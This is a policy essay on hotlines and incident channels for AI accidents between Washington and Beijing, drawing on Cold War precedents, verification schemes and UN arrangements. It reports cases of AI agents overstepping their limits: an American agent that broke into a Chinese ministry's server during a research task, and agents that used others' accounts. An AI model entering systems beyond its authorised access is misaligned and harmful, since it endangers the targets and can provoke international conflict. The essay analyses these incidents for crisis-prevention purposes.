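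The hotline carried its first crisis messages in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean might have thought the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that Israel had apparently hit the ship in error and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. He asked the Soviet leaders to tell others who needed to know, and they passed the message to Egypt.

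An AI accident could put a president in a position similar to Johnson's. He had not ordered the event that caused the trouble and did not yet know much about it, but he could still tell a rival something useful before it had to guess what was happening.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The word "unexplained" is worth including in an agreement on AI incidents, because a government then cannot delay a warning by saying that its investigation is unfinished.

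The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been following one another closely, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres. Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions, and officers met each year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, although better relations between the superpowers probably explain some of the change.

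The agreement regulated conduct that the other side could see, which made violations easy to discuss. It set no limit on the number of ships or weapons. A version for AI agents might list networks that developers must keep their agents out of, starting with nuclear command and early warning. It could require agents to attach a signed identifier to their traffic, and it could bring engineers together once a year to compare logs. An unsigned intrusion could still be an accident, because an agent that strayed might drop its identifier or use someone else's account, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

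### An American agent in a Chinese ministry, hour by hour

The timetable below uses the earlier example of the agent that broke into a ministry's server while researching China's grain imports. In this scenario, the ministry's technicians find the intrusion themselves, and an official is on duty at each end of the channel. The timetable is ambitious, and each step depends on the one before it.

| Hours after discovery | Who learns of the intrusion | What they need to know | What they do |
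|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Ministry technicians and China's cyber authorities | Which machines the intruder reached and whether it is still active | Isolate the machines and save the evidence |
| 2–4 | Chinese duty officer, security services and armed forces | That the intruder's origin is unknown | Hold any response and send Washington a query |
| 4–5 | American duty officer | When the intruder acted and what it connected to | Ask all frontier developers and the intelligence agencies |
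| 5–10 | The developer | Whether its logs match the query | Stop the agent, keep the logs and seal the copied files |
| 10–12 | Chinese duty officer | Which company's agent it was and when it stopped | Check the American message against the ministry's records |
| 24 onwards | Both leaders, then the public | How far the agent got and why | Agree on what to announce |

The Chinese armed forces need to learn early that an inquiry is under way. If they discovered the intrusion on their own, they might prepare a response while civilian officials were still asking questions.

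China's query reveals to Washington that the ministry has a weakness and has noticed the intruder. Sending only a hash of the server's address, a fixed-length code computed from it, would not reliably hide the address. The older internet system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a modern computer could hash them all in seconds or minutes to find the match. Beijing could instead ask about any activity against a wide range of addresses, which would reveal less but slow the developer's search.

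The query also shortens the search by giving the developer an address and an hour to look for. A developer that has kept its logs can then search for a match in an afternoon, whereas looking for any misconduct among billions of runs may take weeks, as it did for OpenAI in the Medicare case.

The American duty officer must ask the intelligence agencies as well as the companies, to avoid calling an American spying operation an accident.

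The first reply could read like this:

> An AI agent run by an American company entered your server at 02:14 on Tuesday, Beijing time. The company stopped it at 13:40 today. The agent also opened an account on a second server, which you may not have found. We do not yet know whether it went further. We will write again at 20:00, even if we have learned nothing more.

Chinese technicians can check nearly all of this themselves. The message does not claim that no American official was involved, because Beijing could not check that and would expect Washington to say it whether or not it was true. Washington can make that claim later, with evidence.

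Revealing the second server is the most persuasive part of the message. A spy would want to keep an undiscovered way in, whereas a company cleaning up an accident has no use for it. Suppose Chinese officials are 80 per cent sure that the intrusion was espionage, and think Washington would reveal the second server 90 per cent of the time after an accident but only 10 per cent of the time after espionage. The message should then lower their suspicion to about 31 per cent. A bare denial, which they would expect every time after an accident and 95 per cent of the time after espionage, would lower it only to 79 per cent.

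An intelligence service might give up a minor foothold to protect a better one. If Chinese officials thought a service that was spying would do this half the time, their suspicion would fall only to 69 per cent. The first message can therefore allow time for an investigation, but it probably cannot establish who was responsible.

If the developer finds the intrusion first, Washington can warn Beijing before anyone there is alarmed. An established channel would keep the warning from looking like another attack, as an unexpected email from a company would. But some American intelligence officials might argue for delaying the warning so they could use the weakness themselves. A rule agreed in advance would make it harder for them to win that argument.

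### When a government prefers not to answer

Sceptics doubt that anyone would answer a hotline in a crisis. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to get Chinese officials to talk to him. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

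China has also suspended its closest equivalent to the annual Incidents at Sea reviews. In August 2022 it cancelled that year's maritime safety talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. If a government can suspend a channel to show anger, that channel may be unavailable when tension is highest.

An official who answers a warning call without instructions may say something the leadership later regrets, so it is safer for the official to wait. Silence also puts pressure on the caller, who has to wonder what is coming. Some Chinese strategists also think that safety arrangements encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer, because a collision would carry less risk. They could object to an AI channel for the same reason, since American developers might spend less on preventing accidents if they knew that a quick message would excuse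 one.

Leaders can also lie over a working hotline. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan president, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited them.

Direct calls between militaries have been more useful in other cases. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to tell him that none was coming. In May 2025, after four days of fighting, India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire in a call on their military hotline.

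The Hainan collision and the balloon incident also differ from an AI accident because China already knew who had done what, so an American call offered little new information. After an intrusion of unknown origin, Beijing would want information that only Washington and American developers could supply. That is a fairly strong reason to expect Beijing to answer a call in calm times. The reason is weaker during a standoff, when Chinese leaders might prefer to blame the United States whatever had happened.

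The sceptics' case can be added to the earlier illustration. Suppose an answered call halves the chance that the victim reads an incident as a hostile act, and China answers 80 per cent of calls in calm times but only 20 per cent in a standoff. The channel then cuts the risk of conflict from one strike on a sensitive system by 40 per cent in calm times, from 0.75 to 0.45 per cent, and by 10 per cent in a standoff, from 14.4 to 13 per cent. Because the risk is so much higher in a standoff, the cut there is larger in absolute terms, at 1.4 percentage points compared with 0.3. Even an unreliable channel could therefore prevent more conflicts in standoffs than in calm times.

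Written alerts should also be less dependent on a response than telephone calls are. The recipient can hold back its armed forces in response to an alert without replying or admitting to having read it.

### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

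The American broadcaster VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", but the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention the armed forces. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). These accounts are compatible, but the evidence for the rule on military AI is Bessent's statement.

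In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden made a narrower but firmer promise, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. Bessent's version would extend the principle to every major operation. That would be a considerable advance if it holds, but a Chinese official could still deny that Xi agreed to it.

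The wording is also vague. An officer who approves a model's list of targets every few seconds counts as "involved", and a cyberattack on a radar network may or may not be "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A more useful text would require that a named officer see the evidence, have time to refuse and be able to cancel the order, though neither government could watch the other's officers to check that they complied.

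The rule addresses only the danger from military use of AI, so it would not apply to the agent in the Chinese ministry, which no armed force launched.

### Proposals that go further

None of these arrangements would do much to reassure a government that fears a rival is about to build a model that would give it a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers signals of restraint as a remedy. In signalling theory, a gesture is convincing only if a government seeking dominance would be unwilling to make it. Mikhail Gorbachev made such a gesture in 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union would have needed those tanks for an invasion, and Western governments could watch them leave by satellite.

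The United States could try something similar by capping the computing power used in a single training run, keeping a new model out of weapons research for a fixed period, or letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival attacked only if it thought an American breakthrough was more than 75 per cent likely. A signal that lowered its estimate from 80 to 70 per cent would make waiting the better choice. The risk is that the United States would fall behind if China accepted the concession but did not slow down. That risk would probably be unwelcome in Washington, since Bessent argued in an interview with CNBC that American developers had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

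A joint allied project would reassure others by sharing control. Several democracies would pool money and chips, build the most capable models together and decide jointly how to use them. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have proposed Intelsat as a model. The United States and its allies founded this consortium in 1964, and it ran the first global communications satellite network. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and more than 100 countries eventually joined.

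A multinational project would give allies a say that they lacked when the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June. Having many members could also make a secret bid for dominance harder to plan. But the project would be slower than one company and, like any arrangement for sharing models, easier to steal from. It might also frighten China more, because the lead would belong to a coalition rather than to the United States alone. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik. That did little harm because two satellite systems can coexist, but two blocs racing to build superintelligence would be much more dangerous.

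Arms control for military AI would restrict what armed forces may do with their models. The most plausible candidates are bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on cyber operations against nuclear command systems. Both sides would benefit from these bans, and neither would have to give up research. A limit on the capabilities of military models would be far harder to agree on, because a government can copy a model in minutes and store it anywhere. Diplomats have so far produced mainly declarations. About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint" for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

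### Proof, secrets and absent companies

All three proposals need some proof that a government is keeping its word. Like the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, this proof could give away secrets. If a government shares records to show that a data centre has not trained a forbidden model, a rival could also learn from them how to train a better one.

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested a partial solution in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would later choose chips at random and check whether their snapshots matched the training history the developer had declared. A machine that both sides trusted could do the comparison and report only whether they matched.

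Inspectors can check a large data centre efficiently by testing a small random sample of its chips. If one per cent of a data centre's 100,000 chips had been used on a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95 per cent of the time. But inspectors cannot sample chips in a building they do not know about, and the two governments would first have to agree on a machine that both trust for the checks.

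The same trade-off arises on a smaller scale after an incident. The best evidence that the agent in the ministry strayed by accident is its full log, including its instructions and reasoning. But sharing that log could reveal how the developer trains its agents and which files the agent read.

Developers are also not parties to any of these agreements. The Incidents at Sea agreement worked partly because the navies that signed it also commanded the ships, whereas Bessent does not command any AI agents. The published terms of the September agreement do not require OpenAI or Moonshot to answer a duty officer's call, and the American accord that developers signed that month is voluntary. Washington would need to bind developers by law or contract before it could promise Beijing a reply within hours. China's government can more easily give its companies orders, but it too depends on them to notice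 what their agents have done.

Developers' engineers could at least attend an annual review. They could interpret the logs, and would learn whom to contact on the other side before they needed to. The drawback would be closer ties between the companies and the state, and Chinese officials might suspect that some of the American engineers also reported to an intelligence agency.

### Russia, the United Nations and smaller states

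Russia has no part in the AI channel. Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19 at the three leaders' first summit, where Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for all three powers. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that the White House promised only dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks in its statement. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) called the agreements modest.

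This leaves a gap, because an American AI agent could enter a Russian ministry's systems as easily as a Chinese ministry's, and Russia is fighting a war in which American technology helps its enemy. But Washington and Moscow opened nuclear risk reduction centres in the 1980s and agreed in 2013 to use them for warnings about cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used this channel in 2016 to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the US presidential election. The two governments could also use it for AI alerts without a new treaty, if both wanted to.

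At the United Nations, smaller states have led most of the work on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution shows what most governments want, but it is not binding. The United States also opposes stronger international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

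A less ambitious UN arrangement, a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident, may be more useful. The UN has kept it since 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. It lists diplomats and technical staff, and regular test messages are used to check that they still respond. States could add AI incidents to it without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence. Australian officials might have read OpenAI's warning sooner if it had reached them through a list like this.

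Smaller states can also carry messages between rivals that will not speak directly. Switzerland represents American interests in Iran, where the United States has no embassy. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Swiss diplomats reportedly passed messages between the two governments within hours and helped limit their retaliation. Singapore might do the same in an AI crisis between Washington and Beijing, and could hold copied files or logs that neither side wanted the other to keep. It would be a less convincing go-between if the AI agent involved had been running in a data centre there.
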